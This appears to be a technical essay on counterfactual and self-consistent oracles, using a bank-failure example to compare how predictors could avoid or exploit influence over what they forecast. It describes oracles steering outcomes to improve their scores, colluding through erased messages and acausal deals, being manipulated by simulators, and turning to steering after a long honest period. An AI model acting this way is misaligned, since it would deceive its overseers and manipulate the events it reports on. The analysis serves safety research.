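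Suppose that our program had returned a blank everywhere, and so had not flagged the bank. If we hold the rival's result fixed, the light is off and the chance of failure is 0.1. If we hold the light fixed, the rival must have flagged the bank, and the chance of failure is 0.15. We cannot choose between these answers by logic alone, because any two of the three facts determine the third, and both programs' results are equally necessary.

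Yudkowsky wants a change in our program's result to change the light but not the rival's result. He proposes keeping logical and physical dependence in separate layers. Logical implications run in both directions among computations, but once a computation has affected something physical, we draw arrows forward from that event. The light is a physical effect of running each program, so changing our program's result changes the light, but the change in the light does not affect the rival.

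Yudkowsky admits that the rule looks ad hoc, but points out that it also handles another case. Suppose a perfect predictor tells you that you and agent X make the same choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and X is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. Your choice doesn't control what is written on the paper, because the predictor learned of the match by comparing your two outputs. Your choice would control the other output if you had instead found the match by analysing two programs before either had run. The same rule would help with near-copies of the forecaster. We have reason to change one program's output along with the other's if we proved from their code that they must agree about our bank, but not if we only saw both output 0.5.

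Drescher replied that deciding what to hold fixed amounts to solving the whole problem of counterfactual reasoning again. I think he is right about the layer of pure computation. The rule covers how to treat the light, but not which mathematical facts follow, in the relevant sense, from the program's result. Classical logic doesn't settle this, because in it a false statement about the result implies everything.

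MacAskill gives an extreme example of how far the change might spread. If 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, physics would rest on different mathematics, and there might be no atoms. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the bank. If the program's last step is to add 0.2 and 0.3, and we make the result 0.9 by changing that sum, the sum also changes in the bank's ledgers. We avoid this by deleting the arrows into the algorithm node, so that its result no longer depends on the steps that produce it. But we must first decide which mathematical facts feed into the result and which follow from it, and we have no experiment that could check our decision.

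### The same questions about the register

Overwriting the register contradicts no mathematical truth, and a clerk could do it. We also don't have to decide whether the lender's program is the same as the forecaster's, because the overwrite doesn't change the lender's answer.

A different output is still impossible in a milder sense. If the equipment works normally and nobody interferes, the past and the laws of nature determine that the screen will show 0.5. Leong makes this objection to causal decision theory, whose hypothetical agent is the sort of person who defects until the moment of decision and then "magically" cooperates. The register intervention likewise needs a cause from outside the model, which *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) calls an external action.

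A physical cause can change a predictor's output register without changing its algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a cosmic ray that strikes a calculator and changes the number it shows. No cosmic ray could change what a program returns in the mathematical sense, because a machine that had been struck would no longer be running the program correctly. The cause must also affect the bank only through the forecast. If a hacker overwrites the screen and also empties some accounts, the chance of failure will be higher than 0.74, and the excess is not an effect of the forecast.

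The register intervention may not be what people usually have in mind. According to Schwarz, when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we imagine your decision procedure choosing one box, not choosing two while your hand takes one. Similarly, someone who wonders what would have happened "had the forecast been 0.9" may be picturing a program that returned 0.9, perhaps because the accounts were worse, so a designer who means a change to the register alone has to stipulate it.

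The program must also ignore the register after writing to it. If it reads the screen and restarts whenever the number is wrong, overwriting the screen changes the computation that was supposed to stay the same. The designer would then have to intervene further downstream, for instance by covering the screen and showing depositors a different one.

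## Which reading gives a no-influence forecast a definite target

A no-influence forecast needs a single number to match, and blanking the register arguably supplies one. We want the forecast that would be correct if nobody received it. When the register is blank, nobody receives the forecast, so what happens doesn't depend on it, and exactly one forecast is correct.

Armstrong and O'Rourke rely on this reasoning for their counterfactual oracle. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, apply it to any predictor that ignores the consequences of its own forecast. Such a predictor treats the rest of the world as constant, so only one prediction is valid.

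A forecast that has to stay correct after people read it offers no such guarantee, as the example of the founder's startup shows. It is also sometimes the wrong thing to ask for. Holtman points out that when we ask a predictor to identify future risks, we want its warnings to turn out false because people acted on them. A self-consistent forecast cannot predict a disaster that people would prevent after reading about it.

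The argument holds for a bank with no lender. Its chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.6r, and blanking the screen makes that chance 0.1 whatever the program returned.

### The lender's copy

It fails when the lender runs a copy. Until now the forecaster has used an ordinary program that returns 0.5. Suppose the designer replaces it with a no-influence predictor, and the lender installs the new program too. With the screen blank, depositors have nothing to react to, but the lender still reads the program's result a from its own machine. The chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.2a, so a correct forecast must satisfy

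a = 0.1 + 0.2a, which gives a = 0.125.

The earlier blank-screen figure of 0.2 is correct only while the lender's program returns 0.5. If the new program returned 0.2, so would its copy, and the chance of failure would be 0.14. Revising the forecast to 0.14 would lower the chance to 0.128, and further revisions converge on 0.125. The no-influence forecast is therefore a self-consistent forecast with weaker feedback.

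For any one program, E(F | E), the expected value given an erasure, is still a single number, because the program returns only one answer on this data. But the number differs between programs, and the designer is deciding which program to build.

There is only one solution here because when a changes, the chance of failure changes by only a fifth as much. A lender with a sharp cut-off can produce two solutions or none, even when the screen is blank and the public has seen nothing. Suppose the lender ignores forecasts below 0.3 and withdraws all credit at 0.3 or above, which raises the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.5. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 are then both correct. If the lender instead rescues any bank whose forecast reaches 0.3, and a rescue lowers the chance of failure from 0.5 to 0.1, then no forecast is correct.

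### Asking again

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle after an erasure. Doing so raises a version of this problem with a second predictor instead of a copy. The users want E(F | E₁, E₂), where E₁ and E₂ are the erasures of the two answers, but the first oracle reports E(F | E₁).

Without the lender, the chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.6r. Suppose each erasure has a probability of 1%. The second oracle is rewarded only when both answers are erased, so it reports 0.1. After the first erasure, there is a 99% chance that depositors read this 0.1, which makes the chance of failure 0.16. The first oracle therefore reports 0.99 × 0.16 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1594. If the users would ask a third oracle after a second erasure, the first oracle reports about 0.195. The more oracles they are prepared to ask, the closer the first oracle's report gets to 0.25, the self-consistent forecast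 for this bank.

The post *What is the risk of asking a counterfactual oracle a question…* examines what harm this does, using the example of someone who will succeed unless told that they will fail. The second oracle predicts success, so the first does too. Neither prediction does any harm, because the forecast that is correct when nobody reads it is still correct when somebody does. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a similar property *top answer preserving*, meaning that the best answer given that the oracle stays silent is also the best answer in general. The bank question lacks this property, since publishing 0.1 makes 0.1 wrong.

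According to the same post, if users kept asking forever, there might be no case in which they received no answer, and so nothing to ground the process. The bank calculation confirms this. If the sequence has a last oracle, the calculation starts from that oracle's 0.1 and works backwards. If it has no last oracle, every report has to be consistent with the next one, and only the feedback determines the result. For the founder's startup, the result could be 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9.

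Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want all their questions answered, and so to repeat an erased question, perhaps unintentionally, in other words or in smaller parts. The predictor then learns from episodes in which people did read its views on the subject. Grouping related questions would partly remedy this, since Armstrong and O'Rourke's design allows a single erasure to cover several questions, with a reward equal to the sum of their scores.

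### Several predictors, and predictors not yet built

Grouping questions doesn't help when the other predictor belongs to somebody else. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its own forecast but people did see the other's. If one forecast isn't a fixed point, the other oracle's best response differs from it, and so on. The two are in equilibrium only at a fixed point.

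Suppose n companies publish forecasts for the bank, there are no lenders, and each forecast has an influence of 0.8/n. If every company blanks only its own forecast and all of them report x, then

x = 0.1 + 0.8 × (n − 1)/n × x.

| Number of forecasters | No-influence forecast when each blanks only its own |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.357 |
| 100 | 0.481 |

The limit is 0.5, the forecast that would be correct if people read every forecast. Rubi and Johannes reach the same conclusion in general terms. Losing one oracle hardly affects a large collection, so hiding a single oracle's answer barely changes what that oracle should predict. The register is blank, as the definition requires, but most of the influence the designer wanted to remove is still in the target world.

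The companies could avoid this by sharing a source of random numbers, so that all their forecasts are erased in the same episodes. The target is then 0.1 for any n. The lender could also join by discarding its copy's result whenever the screen is blank.

Even a single predictor can face the problem. One might ask it to predict a world in which it doesn't exist, so that it has no forecast of its own to take into account. Rubi and Johannes show that this leads to a regress. When someone asks an important question, that is strong evidence that people want a predictor's answer to it. If this predictor doesn't exist, they will probably build another and ask that one. The second predictor would also assume that it doesn't exist, so it would predict the answer of a third, and so on. The answers pass back along this chain until they reach a fixed point, which the original predictor reports.

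For the bank without a lender, a chain that stopped after one, two or three oracles would give 0.1, 0.16 or 0.196, and a chain that never stopped would give 0.25. That last value is the self-consistent forecast, so with an endless chain of imagined successors, removing the oracle leads back to the self-consistent forecast.

According to Rubi and Johannes, avoiding such fixed points requires a world where oracles cannot exist, and nobody knows how to train a predictor to forecast that world. Operators can randomly hide an answer, but they have no similar way to make oracles impossible. Such a world may also be too different from ours to be informative. They suggest it could still contain useful AI safety research, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. It is also unclear what counts as an oracle, since ordinary trading programs and even human investors can make self-fulfilling predictions.

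A less drastic option is to suppose that oracles exist but nobody can ever read their forecasts, as if by a law of nature. People would then have no reason to build a replacement, because its forecasts would be unreadable too. In the bank example, this means blanking the screen, the lender's copy and any later forecaster's screen, which gives a target of 0.1.

### Blanking the algorithm

Blanking the algorithm's result also blanks the lender's copy, so the target is the 0.1 found earlier. The calculation no longer depends on the forecast, so the predictor doesn't have to solve for its own answer.

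This also gives a definite target in the two cases where a blank screen did not. The lender that withdraws credit at 0.3 receives nothing and leaves its credit in place, so the target is 0.1 instead of a choice between 0.1 and 0.5. The lender that rescues banks at 0.3 also receives nothing and doesn't rescue this one, so the target is 0.5, where previously no forecast was correct.

Blanking one algorithm doesn't automatically remove the influence of predictors that run different ones. A proposal from online discussion of counterfactual oracles addresses this case. In its motivating example, one oracle forecasts share prices and another forecasts crop yields, each for a world without itself. Both might release numbers that encode the same dangerous program, which then manipulates prices and harvests to match the forecasts. Each forecast is correct for a world without the oracle that made it,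 because the other oracle's forecast still releases the program. This can happen even if neither oracle is trying to cause it.

The proposal has each oracle suppose that its own algorithm returns "null". With two oracles, the first then forecasts a world where only the second is active. In that world, the second also supposes that its own algorithm returns null, so it forecasts a world with no active oracles. That forecast depends on no other forecast, so it is definite, and the first oracle can base its own forecast on it. With three oracles, each supposes that its own algorithm returns null and relies on the result for the other two. The same step extends to any number of oracles.

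Suppose two companies' forecasts each have an influence of 0.4. Without the first company, the second would report 0.1. The first therefore forecasts 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14, and by symmetry so does the second. Both forecasts are lower than the 0.167 the companies report when each blanks only its own screen. They are above 0.1 because each company's target world still contains the other's forecast, which is reasonable if the aim is to remove only one's own influence.

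One objection is that the proposal requires the second oracle to account for the first having returned null. Otherwise, it still predicts as though depositors will read the first company's forecast. The second oracle's report then depends on the first company's actual report, which depends on the second oracle's report, and the answer is 0.167 again.

The reply to this objection describes how the supposition would work inside a simulation. The oracle searches its simulated world for every process with the same logical structure as itself, including other oracles' attempts to predict it, and deletes their output. The second oracle then finds the first one's result missing from its calculations. The reply's analogy is a simulation that changes the millionth digit of pi to 7 whenever anything computes it. Simulated mathematics books would print the 7, and their counts of 7s beyond that point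 would include it.

The reply works if the second oracle predicts the first by modelling its program, but not if it has only noticed from old records that the first usually reports about 0.14 for such banks. That habit contains no computation of the first oracle's answer for the search to find. So the induction needs an assumption about how the oracles learn about each other. The doubts about supposing that an algorithm returns something it doesn't also apply to it.

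### The cost of a target nobody can observe

Suppose a predictor correctly reports that the chance of failure would be 0.1 if its algorithm were blank everywhere. If the operators then erase the screen, the real copy at the lender still returns 0.1, so the chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.12. The erasure is supposed to check the forecast, but the resulting failure rate is a fifth higher than the forecast, even though the forecast is correct for its target world.

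With about a thousand erased episodes for similar banks, the operators would begin to see the difference between 0.10 and 0.12. But they couldn't tell from it whether the predictor had made a mistake about the bank or had correctly described a world without the copy. If they adjusted the program until its forecasts matched the failure rate in erased episodes, it would forecast 0.125, the target they had meant to avoid.

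Physically blanking every copy would give 0.1 only if the operators have found them all. A planning world like Holtman's can include a blank at the lender, but someone still has to assume what the lender would do without a forecast or test it physically.

Rubi and Johannes mention that replacing every reference to the predictor's own forecasts with a simpler predictor's output or a fixed prior also ends the self-reference. The prediction is then unique. If the simple predictor always reports q for the bank, the target is 0.1 + 0.8q, which is 0.34 for q = 0.3 and 0.5 for q = 0.5. They note that this leaves open which prior or simple predictor to use. A blank is the most natural choice for a forecast meant to have no influence, but fixing any other value everywhere would also give a single answer.

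Operators can produce a world with a blank screen, but which forecast is correct there may depend on the forecast itself. Blanking the algorithm removes that dependence, but someone must first decide which processes depend on the algorithm, and nobody can observe the result. If the designer can find the copies and persuade their owners to join a shared erasure, physically blanking all of them seems best, because it gives 0.1 and operators can check it. Blanking the algorithm is more useful as a statement of what the shared erasure is meant to achieve, and as a reminder that a copy nobody has found will bring the self-reference back.

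### Keeping the influence and asking for consistency

One can also allow the influence and require only that the forecast be correct once people have read it. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues takes this approach to choosing what to release. Its *performative prediction consistency constraint* requires a released value to equal the predictor's own answer given that release. The constraint may have several solutions or none, and the paper assigns that problem to the *scaffold*, the surrounding program that decides what to release, rather than to the predictor. The predictor answers a separate question for each possible released value q, and each question has a single Bayesian answer, so ambiguity arises only when the scaffold has to choose a q.

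Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose a value by explicit, audited rules. The rules might select the consistent value with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If no value is consistent, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. Suppose the government rescues any bank whose published forecast reaches 0.3, which cuts the chance of failure from 0.5 to 0.1. No forecast is then consistent, and the closest is 0.3, which is wrong by 0.2 because the rescue lowers the chance to 0.1.

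The difference between register and algorithm matters much less for a self-consistent forecast, which is about the actual world. There the screen and the lender's copy show the same number, so both readings give 0.5 for the bank. The difference still matters while the scaffold is comparing candidates. Suppose that depositors ignore the screen until it shows 0.4, when a panic adds 0.3 to the chance of failure, and that the lender's copy runs the whole system, including the scaffold. The consistent forecasts are 0.125 and 0.5. But if the scaffold calculates them with the copy's output fixed at 0.5, it gets 0.2 and 0.5. If it then releases 0.2 as the safer of the two, the copy also returns 0.2, and the chance of failure is 0.14. Bengio and colleagues leave deployments with several interacting predictors to later work.

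Heitzig also accepts the influence, but objects to leaving a choice among consistent answers, and proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of one number. Let f(C) be the chance of the event when the oracle announces the set C, and let f(∅), the chance when it gives an empty answer, be the baseline. Requiring only that f(C) lie in C is too weak. The whole range from 0 to 1 always passes, and the founder's {0.1} and {0.9} both pass but share no element, so there is no smallest answer.

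Heitzig therefore imposes a stronger condition. Somebody who hears C may narrow it down to a smaller set C′ and act on that. The announced set should contain exactly the probabilities that can result from doing so:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

A larger C allows more ways of narrowing it down, so the right-hand side can only grow as C grows. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, an operation with this property has a smallest fixed point, which the oracle reports. This set is never empty, because choosing an empty C′ always puts the baseline in it. If announcements have no effect on the event, the set contains only the ordinary forecast.

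Suppose the oracle may answer only with intervals. Heitzig proves that its answer runs from the baseline to the equilibrium reached by repeatedly updating from it, if the chance of the event responds continuously to the announced number and never falls as that number rises, and if announcing a range never provokes a response outside the range of responses to its members. In the bank example, let depositors and the lender react to the midpoint of whatever interval they receive. The baseline with blanks everywhere is 0.1, and repeated updating from there leads to 0.5, so the oracle reports the interval from 0.1 to 0.5. Its midpoint is 0.3, so the actual chance of failure is 0.34, which is within the reported interval.

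The lower end of this interval is the no-influence forecast, and the upper end is the self-consistent one. The calculation assumed that every hypothetical announcement also reaches the lender, which is the algorithm reading. If hypothetical announcements change only the screen, we must hold the lender's copy at the midpoint m of the interval the predictor really returns. The interval then runs from 0.1 + 0.2m to 0.25 + 0.5m, and solving for m gives roughly 0.154 to 0.385. Heitzig's construction takes f as given, so it doesn't determine which of these two intervals is right.

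It also leaves the designer some choices. In a worked version of the startup example, the baseline is 0.4, and updating from it leads down to 0.1. The smallest answer therefore includes 0.1 but omits 0.8 and 0.9, even though both are self-consistent. A variant that starts from the baseline and all the self-consistent numbers gives the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.9. Heitzig calls the choice between the two a real modelling decision. The designer can make it in advance, so the oracle has nothing to select, but the founder may not learn much from an interval as wide as 0.1 to 0.9.

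The table compares the options for the original bank with one lender. The last column is about the world that the forecast describes, because any forecast that people read will influence the actual world.

| What the forecast describes | Target | Is the target unique? | Can operators test it? | Influence left in the target world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen blank, lender's program returns 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes, for a forecaster using a different program | Yes, by erasing the screen | The old program's, through the lender |
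| Screen blank, lender runs the no-influence predictor | 0.125 | Here yes, but a sharp cut-off can give two targets or none | Yes, by erasing the screen | The predictor's own, through the lender |
| Screen and all known copies blank | 0.1 | Yes, if no copies are missing from the list | Yes, if the lender joins the erasure | That of unknown copies and other forecasters |
| Algorithm's result blank everywhere | 0.1 | Yes, once we know what depends on the algorithm | No, and erasing only the screen gives 0.12 | That of other algorithms |
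| Actual world, single self-consistent number | 0.5 | Here yes, but in general there may be several or none | Yes, from ordinary outcomes | All of it |
| Actual world, smallest self-consistent interval | 0.1 to 0.5 | Yes, once the designer fixes the kind of set and the baseline | Partly, by checking that the failure rate falls inside | All of it |

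## What a predictor that reasons about its choice can exploit

Even a predictor with a definite target may have reason to influence events if doing so improves its score. Whether it does depends on what it treats as free to vary, its choice variable. Consider a predictor that deliberates, meaning that it works out what score each forecast would earn and returns the best one. (Training can also select for steering in predictors that never deliberate.)

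Suppose the public screen is always blank, so depositors have no forecast to react to. The lender still runs a copy of the predictor and cuts off credit if the copy's forecast exceeds 0.3. Losing credit raises the bank's chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.98. The operators score the predictor by the squared error of its forecast of whether the bank fails.

Two forecasts are self-consistent. If the program returns 0.1, the lender keeps lending and the bank's chance of failure is 0.1. If it returns 0.98, the lender cuts off credit and the chance is 0.98. The expected squared errors are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. The second is lower because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict than one with a 10% chance of failing.

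A predictor that varies only its own register treats the copy's forecast, which the lender uses, as fixed. If it expects the copy to return 0.1, its best report is 0.1, and if it expects 0.98, its best report is 0.98. It can't use the scores to select between these, because its own register doesn't affect the lender. The outcome depends on its initial expectation. If it gives probability w to the copy's forecast being above 0.3, it reports 0.1 + 0.88w. This exceeds 0.3 once w is above about 0.23, and the copy reasons in the same way, so the lender cuts off credit. A predictor with no incentive to make the bank fail can therefore still bring about the failure by starting out too pessimistic about its copy.

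A predictor that varies its algorithm's result returns 0.98, because the expected penalty for that forecast is 0.0196, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1. Any forecast above about 0.715 scores better than 0.1, so a somewhat inaccurate forecast about a doomed bank scores better than an exactly right one about a sound bank. Checking the predictor's record wouldn't expose the problem, because 98% of the banks given a forecast of 0.98 fail.

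| Target world | Predictor varies its register | Predictor varies its algorithm's result |
|---|---|---|
| Register blank | 0.1 or 0.98, depending on what it expects of the copy; no incentive to make the bank fail | 0.98; an incentive to make the bank fail |
| Algorithm's result blank everywhere | 0.1; no incentive | 0.1; no incentive |

In the bottom row, the lender in the target world receives nothing and keeps lending, so the best report is 0.1 under either choice variable.

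This works only if the blank overrides the predictor's choice inside the target world. The operators score the number the algorithm actually returns, but the lender's copy in the target world must stay blank when that number changes. The score must also come from a model of that world, because scoring against what actually happens to the bank would put the operators back in the top row.

### Oracles that do each other favours

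The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke is in the top row, since its reward comes from episodes in which its screen is blank. Armstrong has since argued that such designs can fail if several oracles reason about each other's choices. An oracle gets no reward in episodes where people read its message, so the message's effects there don't change its reward. But another oracle's message may have been erased in the same episode, and those effects can change that oracle's reward. Each oracle can therefore offer to help the other in episodes that don't affect its own reward. In Armstrong's version of this exchange, each message leads its readers to create an AI system that arranges for the other oracle to score as well as possible.

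Suppose erasures are independent and each has a probability of 0.01. When an erasure hides one oracle's message, people still read the other's 99% of the time, and that message then shapes the world in which the first oracle earns its reward. Taking part in the exchange lowers an oracle's reward only when both messages are erased, because an honest answer would then have scored better. The exchange raises an oracle's expected reward if its gain when people read the other message is more than 1/99 of its loss when they don't.

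The same structure can arise without any hidden message. Suppose two banks have lent heavily to each other, and a published forecast above 0.3 for one raises the other's chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.98. A separate counterfactual oracle forecasts each bank's chance of failure. If one oracle reports 0.97, the chance that the other oracle's bank fails in an episode that counts is 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.971. The table gives an oracle's expected squared error in those episodes.

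| Own report | Other oracle reports 0.1 | Other oracle reports 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.787 |
| 0.97 | 0.847 | 0.028 |

Both oracles do better if both report 0.97 than if both report 0.1, but neither gains by switching alone. If they run the same algorithm and each chooses by varying that algorithm's result, both report 0.97. Oracles with different programs can also both report 0.97 if they use functional decision theory and can predict each other.

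Shared erasures remove the gain, but Armstrong points out that the oracle must also be sure the erasures are shared. If it suspects that other oracles with separate erasures exist, it may act on that suspicion. In the two-bank example, it would need to be about 92% confident that such a partner exists and reasons as it does. It would need less confidence if it lost less from a failed attempt.

### Why causal reasoning is not enough

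Causal decision theory could prevent this, because an oracle that takes the other's report as given has no reason to offer anything in exchange. Two causal oracles that expect honesty from each other both report 0.1. But someone who builds one oracle this way may not control the rest, and Armstrong assumes other people may run theirs with a different design or weaker security.

Suppose our oracle is causal, the other uses functional decision theory, and each knows the other's code. The other commits to reporting 0.97. Our oracle works this out, compares an error of 0.787 with one of 0.028, and reports 0.97 too. The commitment lowers the other oracle's error from 0.09 to 0.028. The other oracle doesn't need to commit before ours chooses, as long as it would report 0.97 whatever ours does and our oracle can foresee this.

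A causal oracle can also choose a message that leads people to build a future AI system sooner, if that system will exist before the forecast comes due and could reward the oracle for the message. Causal reasoning alone gives the oracle a reason to do this, but the later system must be willing to reward help it has already received. If several oracles' forecasts cover overlapping periods, the same arrangement can extend back from one oracle to the next. Armstrong notes that this chain would break if there were even one date that no oracle's forecast covered. Forecasting only a few minutes ahead would also help, because the later system would have very little time to deliver the reward.

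### Assume a default everywhere, then choose

Armstrong's own proposal combines the functional and causal rules. The predictor first supposes that its algorithm returns some default output wherever anyone runs or predicts it, and works out what the rest of the world would then do. It then chooses its own act as though that act had no connection with the supposition. Armstrong calls this *anti-functional decision theory*, or AFDT. With F(x) for the algorithm's result and Act for the physical output, we can write it as

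```
choose the a that maximises  E[ V | do(F(x) = default), do(Act = a) ]
```

When there are two oracles and the default report is 0.1, our oracle first assumes that it will report 0.1. Under that assumption, the other oracle has no reason to report 0.97, so our oracle expects the other to report 0.1 and reports 0.1 itself.

For the threshold lender, the chance of failure under a blank default is 0.1, and the predictor reports 0.1. This is the bottom-left cell of the target-world table, but the designer reached it by changing how the predictor reasons instead of how the operators score it. The default needs care, because with a default of 0.5 the predictor would assume that the lender has cut off credit and would report 0.98. The real copy would also return 0.98, so the forecast would come true.

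AFDT can also make the predictor model the world incorrectly. The earlier lender, for example, rescues any bank whose forecast reaches 0.3. With a blank default, the predictor predicts no rescue and reports 0.5. The lender's copy of the predictor also returns 0.5, so the lender rescues the bank and the chance of failure falls to 0.1, which makes the forecast wrong by 0.4. Armstrong accepts errors of this kind so that the predictor refuses every deal.

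An opponent also gains by making its behaviour look like a fixed fact. If the other oracle would report 0.97 whatever ours did, our oracle's best response under AFDT is still to report 0.97. Armstrong answers that our oracle has to notice that the other has no real interest in reporting 0.97 when ours reports the default. It must also watch for a predecessor that built the other oracle to be stubborn, and in that case reason about what the predecessor would have done. An agent using functional decision theory has to distinguish extortion from honest trade, whereas one using AFDT can act as though neither were happening.

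AFDT is also unstable under self-modification. It takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against its own copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so an agent that uses it has reason to build a successor that doesn't. In the threshold lender example, the predictor would reduce its expected error from 0.09 to 0.0196 by varying its algorithm's result instead of using AFDT. Armstrong warns that designers would have to ensure that neither the predictor nor its training optimises the rule away.

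AFDT also does not solve the problem for oracles that earn their rewards when people read their answers. If each oracle can see the previous one's answer before giving its own, they can build up a harmful result step by step through ordinary causal influence. A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to do this, because the result appears only in worlds where people read the answers.

### Cutting the links to other agents

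*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) describes lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), which changes the causal model that an agent uses to make decisions. Before choosing, the agent finds every path from its decision to a decision by another agent, including its own future self, and cuts the last link. It replaces that link with a fixed prior over its own decision, so it expects others to react to what it usually does, not to the option it is considering.

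In one test problem for LCDT, an agent can steer a human. The agent earns points each time it matches the human's action, and it knows in advance what the human will do in every round but the last. In the last round, the human copies the agent's latest action if the agent has been wrong every time so far, and otherwise acts at random. The last round is worth enough that a causal decision theorist deliberately fails the earlier ones to make the human predictable. An LCDT agent doesn't, because it believes its failures can't affect what the human does.

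Shimi and Hubinger say it is unclear how to compute the prior, but that it makes no difference in their test problems. It does make a difference for a forecast. Suppose depositors read the screen and there is no lender, so that the chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.6r. If the prior over the predictor's own forecasts averages 0.3, the predictor expects the chance to be 0.28 whatever it reports, so it reports 0.28. It has no incentive to steer, but it doesn't give the no-influence forecast of 0.1 unless the prior is a blank.

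LCDT makes no difference in the threshold lender case. The lender's copy isn't causally downstream of the forecaster's output, so LCDT has no link to cut, and the agent reasons exactly as a causal decision theorist would. The discussion under the post includes a similar case, a goalkeeper who has to commit to a side before the striker shoots.

LCDT also requires a causal model in which the agents are labelled. Suppose the lender reads the screen, and a few lines of code cut off credit when the prediction is above 0.3. If the model treats that code as a mechanism rather than an agent, LCDT leaves the link in place and the predictor reports 0.98. Blanking the screen would remove this influence whether or not the code counts as an agent. In a comment on the post, Holtman says that LCDT breaks the last link in a causal chain that influences people, while a counterfactual oracle breaks the first.

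Cutting the last link can leave the agent with strange beliefs. One commenter imagines an LCDT agent that considers burning somebody's kite. The agent expects the kite to be gone but also expects the owner to keep flying it about as often as before. Hubinger accepts this because the agent learns from an uncut model and uses the cut one only for decisions. He sees the purpose as making an agent's faults show up during training instead of staying hidden until later. The authors think the theory is most useful for simulating people or other systems, since a simulator doesn't have to influence anyone.

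### Not knowing which copy one is

Both AFDT and causal decision theory assume that the predictor knows which physical run it is. If the predictor might be the lender's copy, its output might cause the lender to cut off credit. Armstrong notes that even a causal agent may then ask which policy would be best for all its copies to follow.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study this effect in general. In Newcomb's problem, an agent might think it could be a simulation the predictor is running to decide whether to fill the box. Taking one box would then cause the predictor to put the money in, so causal decision theory may recommend it. They prove that, under certain conditions and if the agent has suitable beliefs about where it is, causal decision theory allows the *ex ante* optimal policy, the one the agent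 would choose before the problem began.

In the original lender example with the screen blank, the chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.2t, so a causal predictor that knows it is the forecaster's run reports 0.125, as before, with an expected squared error of 0.109. A predictor that varies its algorithm's result returns 0 instead, which lowers the chance of failure to 0.1 and the expected squared error to 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1.

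Suppose a causal predictor assigns equal probability to being the forecaster's run and the lender's run, and its utility depends on the forecaster's score in both cases. Suppose also that the other run returns 0, and the predictor considers raising its own answer from 0 to q.

- If it is the forecaster's run, the expected error falls by 0.2q − q², because the report moves closer to 0.1.
- If it is the lender's copy, the chance of failure rises by 0.2q. The forecaster is reporting 0, so the expected error equals the chance of failure and rises by the same amount.

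On average the error rises by q²/2, so the predictor stays at 0. It has reasoned causally throughout, but because it doesn't know which run it is, it reaches the same forecast as it would by varying its algorithm's result. This doesn't always happen. With the threshold lender, the predictor would stay at either 0.1 or 0.98, because changing only one run's answer increases the error whichever role that run has.

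Armstrong's remedy is to tell the oracle that it is the one in this box, at this time, answering this question, and that if it isn't, it should behave as if it were. One objection is that a distant superintelligence could be simulating an oracle trained by supervised learning, along with its box, its question and all its training data. The simulated oracle would receive the same statement, so neither oracle could use it to work out whether it is the simulated one.

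Giving the oracle a prior of zero on being inside another AI's simulation wouldn't protect it against a simulator powerful enough to reproduce the whole reachable universe. Designers also can't simply write a prior into a large trained network. Adding an instruction to each question to assume it isn't simulated doesn't help, because the simulator can include the same instruction and then reward whatever answer it chooses.

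LCDT is vulnerable in the same way. A commenter on the post describes a hostile agent that simulates 1,000 copies of an LCDT agent and rewards them for a particular action. If the LCDT agent considers itself equally likely to be any of the 1,001 runs, it is 99.9% sure that it is one of the simulations. A simple check of its action can determine the reward, and because that check is not an agent, LCDT does not cut the link from the action to the reward.

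### Predictors that model themselves

A predictor can also treat its own forecast as evidence about the lender's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose hypotheses are entire "universes", each specifying both the agent's own behaviour and its surroundings. Such an agent is uncertain about what it will do, and learns from its own actions as well as from what it observes.

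When this agent considers an action, it conditions on taking that action. This rules out universes in which it acts otherwise, and those that remain may contain other agents that behave similarly. Under a do-intervention, the agent would learn nothing from the action about which universe it is in. Meulemans and colleagues describe the agent as acting as if its actions decided which universe it lives in.

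One example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which two identical agents each care only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy, but each assigns some initial probability to it. If the other is not a copy, each agent treats the other's policy as an independent draw. With the payoffs in this example, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Suppose the initial probability is 30%, and a randomly drawn policy has a 50% chance of defecting in the first round and a 25% chance of defecting in both of the first two. Both agents defect in round one, and because their moves match, the probability rises to 46%. After another matching defection it reaches 63%, and they cooperate from round three. If the initial probability is too low, they defect forever.

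The same reasoning applied to the threshold lender gives a stricter condition. Suppose the predictor assigns probability s to the lender's program returning whatever its own does, and otherwise expects the lender to get a forecast of 0.1. If it conditions on returning a high forecast, the chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.88s. The bank is then more predictable than under an honest forecast of 0.1 only if this chance exceeds 0.9, which requires s to be above about 91%. But s may rise each time the two programs agree on another bank. A predictor could therefore be honest for a long time and then, without any change to its goal, begin to steer once it has enough evidence that the lender's program matches its own.

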